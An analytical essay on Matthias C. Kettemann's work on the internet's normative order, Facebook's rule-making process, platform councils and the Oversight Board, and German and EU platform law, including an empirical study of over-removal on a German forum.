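# Matthias C. Kettemann on platform law and the legal governance of AI

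## Kettemann's theory of legal order on the internet

Matthias C. Kettemann is a legal scholar who studies who makes the internet's rules and why anyone should accept them. He studied law in Graz, in Geneva and at Harvard, and wrote a doctorate on the legal status of the individual in international law. In 2014 he joined "The Formation of Normative Orders", a research cluster at Goethe University Frankfurt whose members study how societies justify the rules they live under. The postdoctoral thesis he wrote there became his main theoretical book. Since autumn 2021 he has held a chair in innovation, theory and philosophy of law at the University of Innsbruck. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Hans-Bredow-Institut) in Hamburg, he co-heads its programme on how rules emerge online. He also leads research at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin.

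### Rules without a legislator

Several sets of rules apply when someone in Vienna posts a video online. They include Austrian and European law, human rights treaties, the technical standards that allow the video to reach viewers, and the private rules of the platform, meaning an online service such as Facebook or YouTube that carries and ranks what its users post. No parliament has authority over all the bodies that make these rules. In *The Normative Order of the Internet*, Kettemann (2020) set out to explain how the rules can nevertheless form one order.

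Kettemann starts with the telegraph, a workable version of which Samuel Morse presented in New York in 1838. By 1850, Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony had signed a treaty on it. The treaty gave everyone the right to send telegrams and required the states to pass them on quickly. It also let the head of a telegraph station refuse messages that violated law or morality, and required stations to keep copies for two years. Governments never agreed on anything comparable for the internet. Kettemann argues that this is because the technology grew from below, outside the state, and governments later wanted incompatible things from it.

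Kettemann argues that the norms governing the internet already exist and form an order, which lawyers have failed to recognise. He does not ask for a new regime like those that cover the seabed or Antarctica.

The idea of a "normative order" comes from two of the Frankfurt cluster's leading figures, the philosopher Rainer Forst and the legal theorist Klaus Günther. It means a set of rules together with the reasons meant to persuade people to accept them, above all the reasons for political authority and for how a society distributes basic goods. Kettemann applies this to the internet, where the authority may belong to a state or a company and the goods include access to the network and to its content. His order lacks the hierarchy that the legal theorist Hans Kelsen saw in law.

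In a Frankfurt working paper with the same title as the book, Kettemann (2020) sets two conditions for a norm to belong to this order. Its subject matter must have a non-trivial connection to the internet, and the connection must be normative, so a mere fact about the network does not count. The norms that qualify can be national, regional or international, and either public or private bodies can make them. They range from *ius cogens*, the rules of international law from which no state may depart, to technical standards. Kettemann uses the term "tertium" for the technical standards and non-binding declarations that are neither national nor international law.

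The claim that these norms form a *legal* order is difficult to defend for the tertium, because most of it is not formally binding. Kettemann responds that German law includes industrial standards (the DIN norms) as well as statutes and a constitution, and no one concludes that Germany lacks a legal order. He also argues from the function of online norms, which resolve conflicts between regimes and keep the peace, and which people largely treat as law.

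The comparison gives his argument less support than it needs. DIN norms exist within a state that has courts, and some have legal force because a statute refers to them. Kettemann concedes this, as well as the larger point that the global internet has no institutions of its own to make and enforce norms. His fuller answer is that national courts and legislatures gradually take up tertium norms by applying them, rewriting them into statute or referring to them. That is plausible, but it means that much of the order's legal character comes from states.

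### How a norm earns its place

The purpose of Kettemann's order is to protect the internet's integrity and to protect states and societies from misuse of the internet. He assesses new norms by whether they are internally coherent, consonant with the order's other norms, and consistent with that purpose.

The working paper offers a rough checklist for a norm's legitimacy, which Kettemann adapts from the international lawyer Thomas Franck. Franck held that people comply with a rule when they believe that it came about by a proper process. In Kettemann's version, a norm needs both formal and substantive legitimacy. It gains formal legitimacy by emerging from a multistakeholder process, in which governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society make rules together. To be legitimate in substance, it must be definite enough for its purpose, fit the order's core principles and values,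 and adhere to the order as a whole.

A data localisation law, which requires companies to store data inside a country, might pass some of the tests and fail another. It can be definite and fit well with the rest of that country's legislation, but it clashes with the commitment to an unfragmented network, which Kettemann counts among the order's principles.

Kettemann treats ordinary national and international law as already legitimate, so he does not examine every statute this way. His example is the NetzDG, Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which required large social networks to remove certain illegal posts within set deadlines. He accepts that the act may be flawed but sees no reason to doubt its standing as law. A law's legitimacy would come into question only if it seriously breached the order's core principles, for example through a failure to consult those affected at all.

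The tests rest on the idea of justification. Following Forst, Kettemann treats power as the ability to shape, occupy or close off the reasons available to other people. People who live under the order may therefore demand reasons for its norms. Those reasons must be general, meaning that they hold for everyone, and reciprocal, meaning that nobody may claim a privilege while denying it to others. They usually take the form of a story about what the rules are for, an idea Kettemann takes from the American legal scholar Robert Cover, who held that no legal institution has meaning apart from the narratives around it.

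In the book, Kettemann calls a system "liquefied" when its norms have no fixed rank and their binding force varies by degrees, whereas traditional law distinguishes only between legal and illegal. "Self-learning" normativity, a term unrelated to machine learning, means that the order contains rules about rule-making, which its participants use to produce new norms, test them against the existing ones and keep those that fit. He thinks this upsets a theory of law going back to Kant, because the norms no longer come from an identifiable subject but from a process of self-organisation.

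Kettemann therefore predicts that attempts to establish norms at odds with the order's key principles will fail. This is the theory's boldest claim, and there is evidence against it. Kettemann names Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and other states that press for national control of the network, with data localisation laws and penalties for online dissent. Chien-Huei Wu identifies an authoritarian turn in the "cyber order" in one of a set of journal articles that Kettemann introduced with Golia and Kunz (2021). If such national rules last for years, either the prediction is wrong or "fail" means only that they do not win general acceptance, which is a much weaker prediction.

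### Froth, friction and fractures

Kettemann acknowledges that the order is untidy and gives a chapter to disorder. That chapter's vocabulary may be the most useful part of the book.

*Normative froth* is the piling up of norms on the same matter with no ranking among them. Kettemann's main example is the fashion for declarations of internet governance principles. The book lists 25 collections from 2005 to 2013, including texts by UNESCO, the G8, a group of states around China and Russia, and the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. About ten appeared in 2011 alone. In the Frankfurt paper, Kettemann sums up the problem as 18 declarations on 22 issues with no references back to language already agreed, taking the figures from a 2013 comparison by Jeonghyun Baak and Carolina Rossini.

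On topics of internet freedom, the declarations overlapped by as much as 80 percent. Kettemann admits that this could be a sign of consensus, but he thinks the variations between the texts caused confusion. Civil society groups wrote of human development where companies wrote of economic progress, so nobody could tell whether they had agreed on anything. Even within a single text, such as the Council of Europe's ten principles of 2011, restatements of binding law are mixed with policy wishes and engineering maxims, and a reader cannot easily tell which sentence obliges a government to do what. The counts establish duplication but do not measure how much confusion it caused, which Kettemann judges from his reading of the texts.

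*Normative friction* is an actual conflict between norms or judgments. In 2000, for example, a Paris court ruled on a suit against Yahoo by an anti-racism league and a Jewish students' union, and American courts were still dealing with the aftermath in 2006. Friction also arises between public and private interests, as when police want customer data that a company has good reason to keep secure.

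Kettemann uses the term *fractures* for conflicts so deep that they call the whole order into question. States disagree over whether the network should be universal or divided along borders, and over how the UN Charter's rules on force apply to cyberattacks. Mass surveillance, in which he includes Germany's, has damaged trust in the network.

If left unchecked, these forces lead to *fragmentation*, the splitting of the internet along technical, commercial or political lines. Even welcome judgments can contribute, as when the European Court of Human Rights creates a regional regime by giving some services special monitoring duties. Kettemann contrasts fragmentation with what he calls the internet's invariants, technical constants that hold the network together and that law can reinforce.

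However, Kettemann argues that values should steer technical standards, and that no one should accept a rule merely because somebody calls it technically necessary. In one thesis he mixes description with prescription, writing that the order's values *do* define how the technology develops and that they *must* come to influence standard-setting. If these values already defined how the technology develops, there would be little need to say that they must influence standards.

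### What international law requires

Kettemann gives international law the central place in the internet's legal order, partly because he finds the alternatives inadequate. He argues that the internet's integrity, by which he means its security, stability, robustness, resilience and functionality, concerns everyone. Companies cannot deal properly with the harm they cause others, democratic governments can fall under corporate influence, and authoritarian governments do not answer to their people. He therefore considers international law the most legitimate instrument for protecting this shared resource. He had already argued in a 2017 article that protecting cybersecurity is in the common interest of all states.

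No treaty protects the internet directly, and Kettemann finds no rule of customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do in the belief that they are obliged to, that does so either. He describes indirect protection from two sources. The first is human rights treaties, which oblige states to respect and protect privacy and free expression online, and this requires a working network. The second is general principles of international law, under which states may not intervene in one another's domestic affairs, must avoid causing harm across borders, and must exercise due diligence to prevent it. A UN group of government experts confirmed in 2013, and again in 2015, that international law applies online.

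In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an expert body, proposed that neither states nor anyone else should intentionally and substantially damage the internet's "public core", the basic infrastructure on which the rest of the internet depends. Kettemann holds that this created no new duty, because customary international law already forbids states to damage infrastructure that the internet's integrity requires. This is hard to reconcile with his finding that custom offers no direct protection. The duty has to be inferred from general principles and the common interest, which leaves governments room to dispute it.

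Other lawyers are less confident that the existing law suffices. Theodore Christakis and Karine Bannelier wrote in 2018 of a "huge void" in regulation after talks in the UN expert group had collapsed. Kettemann replies that there is no void, since the order he describes is flexible enough to cover cybersecurity. The two sides are partly talking about different things. He is right that rules exist, but some states reject the application of the UN Charter's rules on force until investigators can identify attackers more reliably, a dispute he lists among the fractures he identifies. A rule whose application the main powers dispute gives limited protection to anyone under attack. *'This is Not a Drill'*, his 2019 chapter on international law and cybersecurity, appeared in a new edition by Kettemann and Müller (2025).

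### The Austrian Facebook case

An Austrian dispute shows how the theory can be applied to a concrete conflict. In 2016 a Facebook user shared an article with a picture of the Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek and called her a "lousy traitor", a "corrupt oaf" and a member of a "fascist party". Facebook refused to remove the comment, and she went to court. In December 2016 the Vienna Commercial Court ordered the company to delete the post and any recognisable repetition of it. An appeal court narrowed the order to verbatim copies.

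The Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a broader order was compatible with the E-Commerce Directive, which forbids states from imposing general monitoring duties on hosting services. It also asked about a worldwide order. In 2019 the European court ruled that the directive does not prevent worldwide removal, provided that national courts respect international law. In September 2020 the Austrian Supreme Court restored the original order.

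Many observers feared that a national court was deleting speech worldwide. The Associated Press had already reported the 2017 appeal ruling that way in *Austrian Court Says Facebook Must Delete Hate Postings Worldwide*, and Media Defence summarised the Supreme Court's decision similarly. Fortune (2017) had written that companies could either obey such orders and encourage global censorship, or refuse and risk fines in the tens of millions.

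Kettemann, Georg Kraml, Felicitas Rachinger and Clara Rauchegger disagreed in *No “Censor for the World”* (Verfassungsblog, 2020). Their argument is mostly about procedure. An Austrian court extends an order beyond Austria only if the plaintiff expressly asks for it, and Glawischnig-Piesczek had not asked. The first order did not specify a territory because Austria was the obvious default. In 2017 the Supreme Court had accepted geoblocking, which hides a post from users in one country, as sufficient compliance. Only two sentences of the fifteen-page 2020 ruling mention worldwide effect, and they leave the question open.

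The appeal court had rejected Facebook's request to limit the order to Austria, which fits this reading badly. Kettemann and colleagues attribute the rejection to a misunderstanding, saying Facebook had asked for a limit to posts *submitted from* Austria when it should have asked for a limit to posts *visible in* Austria. They grant that the exchange is hard to reconstruct.

In March 2020 the Supreme Court had ruled in a parallel case, a suit by the broadcaster ORF against Facebook. According to IPKat (2020), a blog on intellectual property law, the court thought a worldwide injunction permissible where personality rights were at stake, but ORF had not applied for one. The ruling confirms the procedural rule on which Kettemann and colleagues rely, but it also suggests that a plaintiff who does apply for a worldwide injunction may well succeed. Although the critics were wrong about what the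 court ordered in 2020, they had better grounds to worry about its future orders. Kettemann and colleagues expected the question to return in the main proceedings, though they add that courts elsewhere can refuse to enforce a foreign order that violates their basic legal principles.

In the terms of the 2020 book, the case combines norms from all three levels. Austrian law on insult and the use of pictures provided the basis for the claim, a European directive limited the remedy, and international law set the outer boundary. A worldwide order would have caused conflict because a comment that is unlawful in Vienna may be protected speech in another country. Geoblocking avoids that conflict by technical means, but it makes the internet more fragmented by showing different things in different countries, which is also a drawback under Kettemann's theory.

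The three tests do not establish which of the two evils is worse. One can argue that a worldwide court order serves the purpose of the legal order, by protecting a person from misuse of the network, or that it undermines that purpose, by letting one country's law govern everyone. Kettemann's theory helps to identify this conflict but leaves the decision to ordinary law. Here, a rule of Austrian procedure about what plaintiffs must ask for decided the matter.

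### Does the theory flatter private rules?

The printed endorsements of Kettemann's book come from scholars with ties to him or his work. Forst and Günther, who devised the concept of a normative order, endorsed it, as did Wolfgang Schulz, the director of the Hamburg institute, and Wolfgang Benedek, who supervised Kettemann's doctorate. The preface thanks all four. Their approval shows that the book succeeds by the standards of its own school, but is little evidence of how a sceptic would judge it.

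A sceptic would probably first object to the word "legal", because calling something part of a legal order gives it standing. If a company's rules about what users may post belong to the same order as human rights treaties, the company begins to look like a lawmaker, although nobody elected it and its users had no say. On this view, the theory makes private power seem legitimate by describing it in the language of public law.

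Kettemann has a good reply, which is that a norm can belong to the order without being legitimate. He writes that no general claim about the legitimacy of the order's norms is possible. Norms of the third category have the qualities of legal norms only if they pass human rights-based checks on how they come about, what they contain and how they operate. Rules that a platform's staff drafted behind closed doors would therefore belong to the order but fail the check on how they came about. Calling them norms may even help their critics, because whoever issues a norm owes reasons for it.

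Kettemann also concludes that the order *as a whole* is legitimate, because some order is necessary to protect people both in their use of the internet and from its dangers. This does not follow, since people may need some order and still have good reason to reject the existing one.

The formal test is also weaker than it looks because it depends on multistakeholder processes. Kettemann himself complains that governments use the word "multistakeholder" so loosely that it no longer reliably identifies participation that confers legitimacy. He represented academics on the executive committee of NETmundial, a 2014 conference in Brazil on the future of internet governance. In the book, he treats the conference's closing statement as the most normative basis that internet governance has, but finds a few pages later that its principles had no substantial influence.

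The theory can still describe where online rules come from, but the objection counts against moving from describing those rules to approving of them. It applies most strongly to private rules, which no parliament or treaty backs. Kettemann has since returned to the concept with A. S. Tiedeke in a 2025 handbook chapter, which HIIG lists as "Normativities, Normative Orders, and Pluralism". The title refers to more than one order, whereas the book had argued for a single one. Whether a particular company's rules could pass his test depends on who takes part in writing them, which theory cannot settle. Kettemann also investigated this in a study of Facebook.

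## How platforms write their rules, and the proposal for platform councils

In late August 2019 Kettemann spent a week at Facebook's headquarters in California, watching employees work on the company's community standards, the private rules that set what users may post. He ran the project with Wolfgang Schulz of the Hamburg institute, and they reported the results in *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion* (Kettemann and Schulz, 2020). They wrote that nobody had yet systematically studied how a social network develops its rules, as opposed to how its moderators apply them.

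### A week with the rule-writers

Facebook's Product Policy team writes the standards. According to the German abstract of *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion*, Kettemann sat in on all the team's meetings that week. He joined further meetings and interviews online in October and November. He wrote 751 numbered notes and followed fifteen parallel rule changes. The staff knew he was studying them, and he took no active part. Because he is an internet lawyer and might see norms everywhere, the researchers wrote a guide beforehand to keep him to observation. They also analysed documents and returned to key participants for final interviews in December.

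The institute paid for the study. Facebook read the text before publication to check for confidential information and asked for no deletions. A more serious problem is that nobody else can check the evidence, because the institute's agreement with Facebook bars it from sharing the notes. Kettemann and Schulz do not say how many interviews or meetings there were. They say that more than fifty people work closely on each change, but not how many of them Kettemann interviewed. They call the study a snapshot that does not allow generalisation, and the people he observed knew that a scholar was present.

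### From complaint to community standard

In 2009, Facebook's guidance for moderators filled about a page, the company's Dave Willner recalls in a history of its rules by the legal scholar Kate Klonick. It listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people. Ten years later, about a hundred employees attended the meeting where the company decided on a change to the rules.

A change to the rules on hate speech may begin with an employee's own initiative, comments from users or criticism in the media, according to *Setting Communication Rules for 2.7 Billion People* (2020), the Hans-Bredow-Institut's press release on the study. Staff also collect signals from moderators and research. They cannot act on everything, and in late 2019 they were testing a scoring scheme to help them choose. One score measured what a change would achieve, based on how serious and common the harm was and whether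 moderators could cope with the new rule. The other measured how contested the subject was.

Once the change becomes a priority, a coordinator takes charge and presents it to the Product Policy Forum, a meeting of about 30 employees at headquarters and about 75 in offices around the world. A working group then plans the research and consultation. Facebook's own researchers review the literature, while a Stakeholder Engagement team talks to campaign groups and academics, mostly in private video calls. The working group discusses summaries of these conversations, asks senior management for its view and rehearses the presentation. At a later Forum, participants weigh the alternatives and decide whether to adopt the new rule. Staff settle the final wording, train the moderators and publish the change. Facebook also put the Forum's minutes online.

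Under the trial scheme, staff could skip this process for a proposal of low importance but high controversy, and instead update the moderators' guidance and training material. This is a weakness, because staff may then settle a disputed question without outsiders seeing it.

The consultation has limits too. Facebook once let users vote on its standards, without success, and now looks for people who can speak on behalf of others. Staff return to those who were helpful before and ask them whom else to call, so the group becomes more stable over time. The company usually keeps the names confidential. Kettemann found the consultation calls open and friendly, though in at least one the rule under discussion was too detailed for some of the organisations to follow. He also heard staff refer to outsiders' views when they explained a draft. Schulz said in the press release that outsiders had "a much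 more important function than we suspected". That may be right, but he and Kettemann do not show what the consultation changed in any particular draft.

### Procedure in place of law

In the working groups and the calls with outsiders, Kettemann heard no employee cite a concrete human rights norm, not even those who had worked with human rights documents before. Staff seldom tied their concerns to national law either. They wanted a "thoughtful" rule that "makes sense" and gives users "voice", the company's word for free expression. American law on free speech and equality had some influence on the process. Otherwise, Kettemann and Schulz conclude, Facebook was building its own normative order, with its own rules and justifications, largely without reference to state law or international human rights. Their conclusion is about how staff drafted the rules. Facebook still had to obey the law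 of the countries where it operated, including Germany's NetzDG.

Kettemann also heard no one argue for or against a rule on commercial grounds. He and Schulz are cautious about this, since staff may have already absorbed such considerations or discussed them in meetings he did not attend. They do not doubt that commercial success is a significant unstated influence. They think a *product* team writes the rules because the rules are part of what Facebook sells, but they acknowledge another reading, in which Facebook sells users' attention to advertisers.

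Facebook took its procedure for making rules from the state. The process has timelines, notice periods, chances to comment and a formal decision, and Schulz compared its way of balancing interests to that of a legislature. Kettemann and Schulz use the term "throughput legitimacy" for the legitimacy a rule gains from the quality of the process behind it.

Kettemann and Schulz argue that procedure can increase a rule's legitimacy even when the company keeps the final say, and can make the rule easier to accept for people who dislike the result. They do not claim that procedure is enough to make a rule legitimate. They want national legal systems to connect more closely with private orders, and they expected the Oversight Board, the outside body that Facebook was then setting up to review its content decisions, to add a public element. In a later report, *Platform://Democracy* (2023), they call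 private orders based on contracts legitimate in principle, and define "enhanced legitimacy" as additions that make a platform's influence on public debate "appear (more) just", either through participation or through closer ties to human rights.

"Appear" is an unfortunate word, since a good procedure can make a rule look fair without making it so. The comparison with a legislature also fails at the decisive point, because the people Facebook consults cannot dismiss its rule-makers as voters can dismiss lawmakers. Kettemann and Schulz could not establish at what stage Facebook's leaders at the time, Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, stepped in, and they note that some changes came entirely from the top.

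Later events bear this out. At the start of 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta, formerly Facebook, would loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity and roll back fact-checking in the United States. The Oversight Board sharply criticised the changes that April (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). Whatever consultation came before the announcement, outsiders had no means of stopping the changes.

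### Who would sit on a platform council

In January 2021 several platforms suspended Donald Trump, then US president. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, objected that managers rather than lawmakers were making such decisions. Kettemann and Fertmann (2021) start from her objection in *Platform-Proofing Democracy*. They propose platform councils, also called social media councils, in which outsiders advise on or review a platform's rules and decisions. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 had promoted the idea, and David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, took it up in 2018, using press councils as his model.

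Kettemann and Fertmann would mix experts with representatives of society on platform councils. Without experts, a council may write rules with unintended consequences, but a council of experts alone would add little democracy. For Germany, they look to the councils that supervise public broadcasters. Unions, employers, churches and environmental groups send members to these councils, and the Constitutional Court regards those members as trustees of the general public. Such councils leave many people out, so Kettemann and Fertmann suggest choosing some members by lot.

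They are more hesitant about what powers a council should have. A company can ignore a council that only advises, but it is unlikely to volunteer for one that can dictate its rules. Based on the evidence available in 2021, they favour a council that both hears complaints and helps draft the rules. They insist that it also examine measures users cannot see, such as the ranking of posts or the quiet demotion of an account, because users do not complain about what they have not noticed.

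A council for one company is the easiest to set up, but a council for the whole industry would be more independent because it would not depend on a single firm for funding. Competition law may limit how far rivals can cooperate, though. National councils would know their country's language and politics, and a global association could link them. Kettemann and Fertmann expect the first councils to be voluntary. German constitutional law bars the state from interfering in how public opinion forms, so it is unclear how far parliament could require a council for decisions that the state may not make itself. Politicians could still press companies to take part, and courts could later draw on a council's decisions when interpreting the law.

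### What the worldwide project changed

The two authors admitted that they had too little evidence to say which design works best. The Platform://Democracy project, which the Mercator Foundation funded in 2022 and 2023, was meant to provide some. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut, 35 researchers from six continents studied existing media, AI and television councils and wrote four regional reports. The African report covers Kenya's 2022 elections and the Ghanaian site GhanaWeb, among other cases. The Americas report has chapters on Brazil, technical expertise and enforcement. The Asia-Pacific researchers examined an Iranian education platform and councils that the Indian executive appoints, and the European researchers looked at broadcasting councils and how platform councils might fit into EU law.

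The project did not find a best design. Kettemann and Schulz report "limited evidence" on how to build a council and recommend trying several models in parallel, within a framework that states set and companies fill in. They also describe a trade-off between breadth and speed. Ann-Kristin Ziesemer's summary for general readers, HIIG's *More Power to the People* (2024), explains that the more interests a council has to consider, the longer it takes to decide.

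Kettemann seems to have changed his view of the broadcasting councils as a model. In 2021 he and Fertmann called them promising. Two years later he and Schulz wrote that a council which judges individual posts runs into problems of representation that are "almost impossible to solve", because hardly any associations still speak for large parts of society. They proposed instead a commission of experts similar to the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional questions. The commission would work on rules of special public interest, such as exceptions for public figures, the treatment of news media and the diversity of what algorithms recommend, but would not judge individual posts.

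This is a retreat from participation, although perhaps a realistic one. The commission would draw its members from research centres and expert networks much like those that Kettemann and Schulz help to lead. The American legal scholar Gowder (2023) took the opposite approach in the same year. *Platform Democracy Now!* proposes several layers of councils that would both make rules and decide cases across the whole platform economy.

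### The Oversight Board in 2026

Kettemann and Fertmann treated Meta's Oversight Board as the first important example of a council, but warned against making it the model. The board began work in 2020 with academics and civil society figures as members. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), it ordered the removal of a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees, which Meta had left up. On general policy, the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must respond to but need not follow.

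The Board therefore has the complaints function that Kettemann and Fertmann wanted, and about half of the drafting function. It has no members chosen by lot and no national branches. Its founders left room for other companies to join, though Kettemann and Fertmann doubted that any would want to, given its closeness to Facebook. According to Tolomia, work for anyone but Meta was still under discussion in May 2026. The Board has also turned to AI on its own initiative. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes one attempt to extend the Board's influence to AI, and in October the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) addressed AI developers directly.

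The Oversight Board's weak point is its funding. It has received more than $280 million from Meta through a trust from which the company cannot take funds back, but the trust protects only what Meta has already paid in. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (April 2026) reports that Meta cut the Board's budget in 2026 and told members it might stop paying after 2028. In May, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that operations were secure through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives the new sum as $13 million. In 2024, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), Meta had promised at least $30 million each year.

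### Capture, weakness, scale and distance

Kettemann and Fertmann think the main risk is that companies will set up councils for show. They point to the advisory councils of TikTok and Twitter, which had no independent structure. Twitter dissolved its council after a change of owner. They want councils to report which of their proposals the company has carried out, researchers to get the data to verify this, and civil society to keep watch. This publicity would expose a sham council, but it would not keep an honest one going if its only sponsor lost interest. Their proposal for an industry-wide council is a better answer, but no one has yet built one.

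States can also capture a council. German constitutional law offers some protection, but many countries have nothing similar. In the African report, Khadijah El-Usman observes that governments' rules for platforms often conflict with human rights. Kettemann and Schulz ask how to keep "bad actors" from taking over a council, but offer no answer beyond the hope that several councils would hold one another to account.

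A council also cannot force a company to obey. Kettemann and Fertmann concede this, but reply that public pressure seemed to work on Facebook in the Board's first months, as far as anyone could tell without better data. Later evidence partly supports them. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, and MediaPost puts the share it has implemented at about 75 percent. In an appendix, Meta tracks 89 of them for the second half of 2025 and marks 21 as complete and 49 as in progress. Meta therefore acts on much of the advice, often slowly, but remains free to ignore the recommendations it finds most burdensome.

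The Board also reviews only a tiny share of what Facebook removes. By March 2021 it had decided a dozen cases, while Facebook, by Kettemann and Fertmann's estimate, removed around three million items a day. The quarterly total they cite, 116.7 million, works out to about 1.3 million a day. After about five years the Board had issued some 200 rulings. Its decisions come late as well. When it ruled on a deleted breast cancer post in January 2021, the awareness campaign the post belonged to had been over for months.

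Kettemann and Fertmann reply that a council should pick a few leading cases and use them to improve the whole system, rather than try to correct every mistake. In the EU, users can also take individual complaints to the out-of-court dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 regulation on how online services handle illegal content, complaints and risks to society. Their reply is sound if the company learns from the leading cases, and the evidence on that is mixed. In September 2026, the Oversight Board called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). A month later, it complained of a series of failures involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil (IANS, 2026, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*).

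Critics from outside Europe and North America object that a global council does not know the places it judges. Nashilongo Gervasius Nakale examined the Oversight Board's African cases for the project and found that it applied universal standards with little regard for national or regional law and seldom consulted local people. Kuda Hove proposed voluntary national councils instead, modelled on the bodies that regulate the print media. Kettemann and Schulz adopt much of this. They suggest national councils for local conflicts, regional ones where countries share languages and politics, and a global one for problems that cross borders, such as disinformation campaigns. But they do not say who would fund the councils in poorer countries, or why a European-style commission would understand Kenya or Nigeria any better than the Board does.

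## European platform law, free expression and automated moderation

Unlike a platform council, which has only the powers a company grants it, a legislature can impose duties and fines on platforms. Germany did so in 2017 with the NetzDG. The EU followed in 2022 with the DSA, which covers many more services and gives users rights against them. Kettemann defends the European approach, although research he co-wrote contains evidence that platforms misapply the law.

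### Deadlines, fines and the fear of over-removal

The NetzDG took full effect in January 2018, after a public controversy that *Content Moderation and the Quest for Democratic Legitimacy* examines. The law required large networks to act on complaints about posts that broke certain existing sections of the German Criminal Code, including those on incitement to hatred and insult, but it created no new speech offences. A network had 24 hours to remove a manifestly illegal post and usually a week for a less obvious one. Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany* that fines could reach 5 million euros. The general law on regulatory offences raised that limit tenfold for companies.

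Critics feared that these rules would encourage "overblocking", the removal of lawful posts. Moderators would delete posts when in doubt, because the network risked a fine for leaving up an illegal post but little more than a user's annoyance for deleting a lawful one. The fines applied to systematic failures in handling complaints, not to single wrong decisions, which weakened this incentive but did not reverse it.

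Kettemann worked on the NetzDG early. HIIG lists "Problems and Potential of the NetzDG" (title translated from German), a 2019 collection of five expert opinions that he edited with Schulz and Amélie Heldt. He has since accepted the critics' reasoning in general terms. In HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), he and Schulz write that a law encourages excessive caution if it consistently punishes missed illegal posts more severely than mistaken removals.

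German lawmakers later tried to correct the imbalance by requiring networks to let users contest removals. That requirement breached European law, according to netzpolitik.org's *NetzDG-Reform ungültig*, and Meta did not have to comply. The DSA, which replaced most of the NetzDG in 2024, now gives users throughout the EU a similar right.

### What one German forum deleted

Outsiders seldom see the posts a platform deletes, so they can rarely check whether it deletes too much. Wagner and colleagues obtained all 2,887,228 posts that users of an unnamed, medium-sized German forum wrote between January and April 2019, including the deleted ones. Paid staff and volunteers moderated the forum. The researchers drew two random samples of 800 posts, one from everything on the forum and one from the deletions.

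Two advanced law students then judged each post. They used the catalogue of speech laws and private rules that Tiedeke, Kettemann and colleagues (2020) had compiled in *What Can Be Said Online in Germany and Austria?* Under criminal law, a post counted as illegal if a conviction seemed more likely than an acquittal. The students did not know what the forum had decided, or that one sample consisted entirely of deleted posts. Three senior colleagues helped settle disagreements.

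In the sample of all posts, the forum had deleted 83, or about one in ten. It gave a legal reason for three of these deletions, but the researchers thought all three posts were lawful. They considered seven other posts illegal. The forum had deleted two of these without recognising them as illegal and left five online.

The sample of 800 deleted posts is more troubling. Moderators had marked 29 as illegal, but the researchers agreed in only three cases, all involving the sale or promotion of illegal drugs. For 21 of the 29, they found no ground for removal in either the law or the private rules. They also judged 28 posts illegal that the forum had deleted for other reasons. They could justify only 166 of the 800 removals on any ground. The removals they could not justify included a comment that Germany would only harm itself by leaving the EU in protest at British politics, which the forum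 had deleted for "custom" reasons.

The forum received an average of 24,060 posts a day. Wagner and colleagues estimate that it deleted about 81 lawful posts a day as illegal and left about 150 illegal ones online. Their confidence interval for the second figure runs from 60 to 229, even at a confidence level of only 80 percent.

The study has other limitations. The private rules in the catalogue came from Facebook and one medium-sized German platform. A forum may delete posts for more ordinary reasons, such as repetition or straying from the topic, so the estimated share of unjustified removals may be too high. The two students agreed on 92.5 percent of the deleted posts and 97 percent of the general sample, but when nearly every post is lawful, two people who each flagged a handful at random would also agree more than 90 percent of the time. The students gave the same reason for illegality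 for only one of the seven illegal posts in the general sample.

Even allowing generously for such errors, the forum often ignored both the law and its own rules. The evidence that the NetzDG caused this is much weaker. The law was cited in only 3.6 percent of the deletions, though moderators worried about illegal content may also find it easier to delete posts under house rules, which require no legal analysis. All the posts date from after the act took full effect, so the study cannot compare them with an earlier period.

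Wagner and colleagues recommend legal training and more time for moderators, regular audits, and easier access to data for researchers. They also want "misinterpretation-aware" regulation, meaning that drafters should expect platforms to misread laws and should plan for the consequences.

### One comment under the DSA

Suppose the comment about leaving the EU appeared on a large platform today and another user reported it as illegal. The user would have to identify where the comment is and explain why they consider it illegal. The platform must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise. It must decide promptly, carefully and objectively, but the DSA sets no general 24-hour deadline.

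If the platform removes the comment, it must tell the author why. It has to name the law or the clause in its terms that it relied on, describe the relevant facts and disclose any use of automated tools. Giving only the word "custom" as the reason would not meet these requirements. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. A user whose report the platform rejected can also complain.

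If the complaint fails, the author can turn to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs the author little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. The author can also go to court at any stage, and only a court can force the platform to restore the comment.

Kettemann and Schulz regard this shift of power from platforms to users as the DSA's real innovation. They describe it as a set of duties for services with more than 45 million EU users, which understates its reach. The duty to give reasons covers every service that hosts users' posts, and only small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

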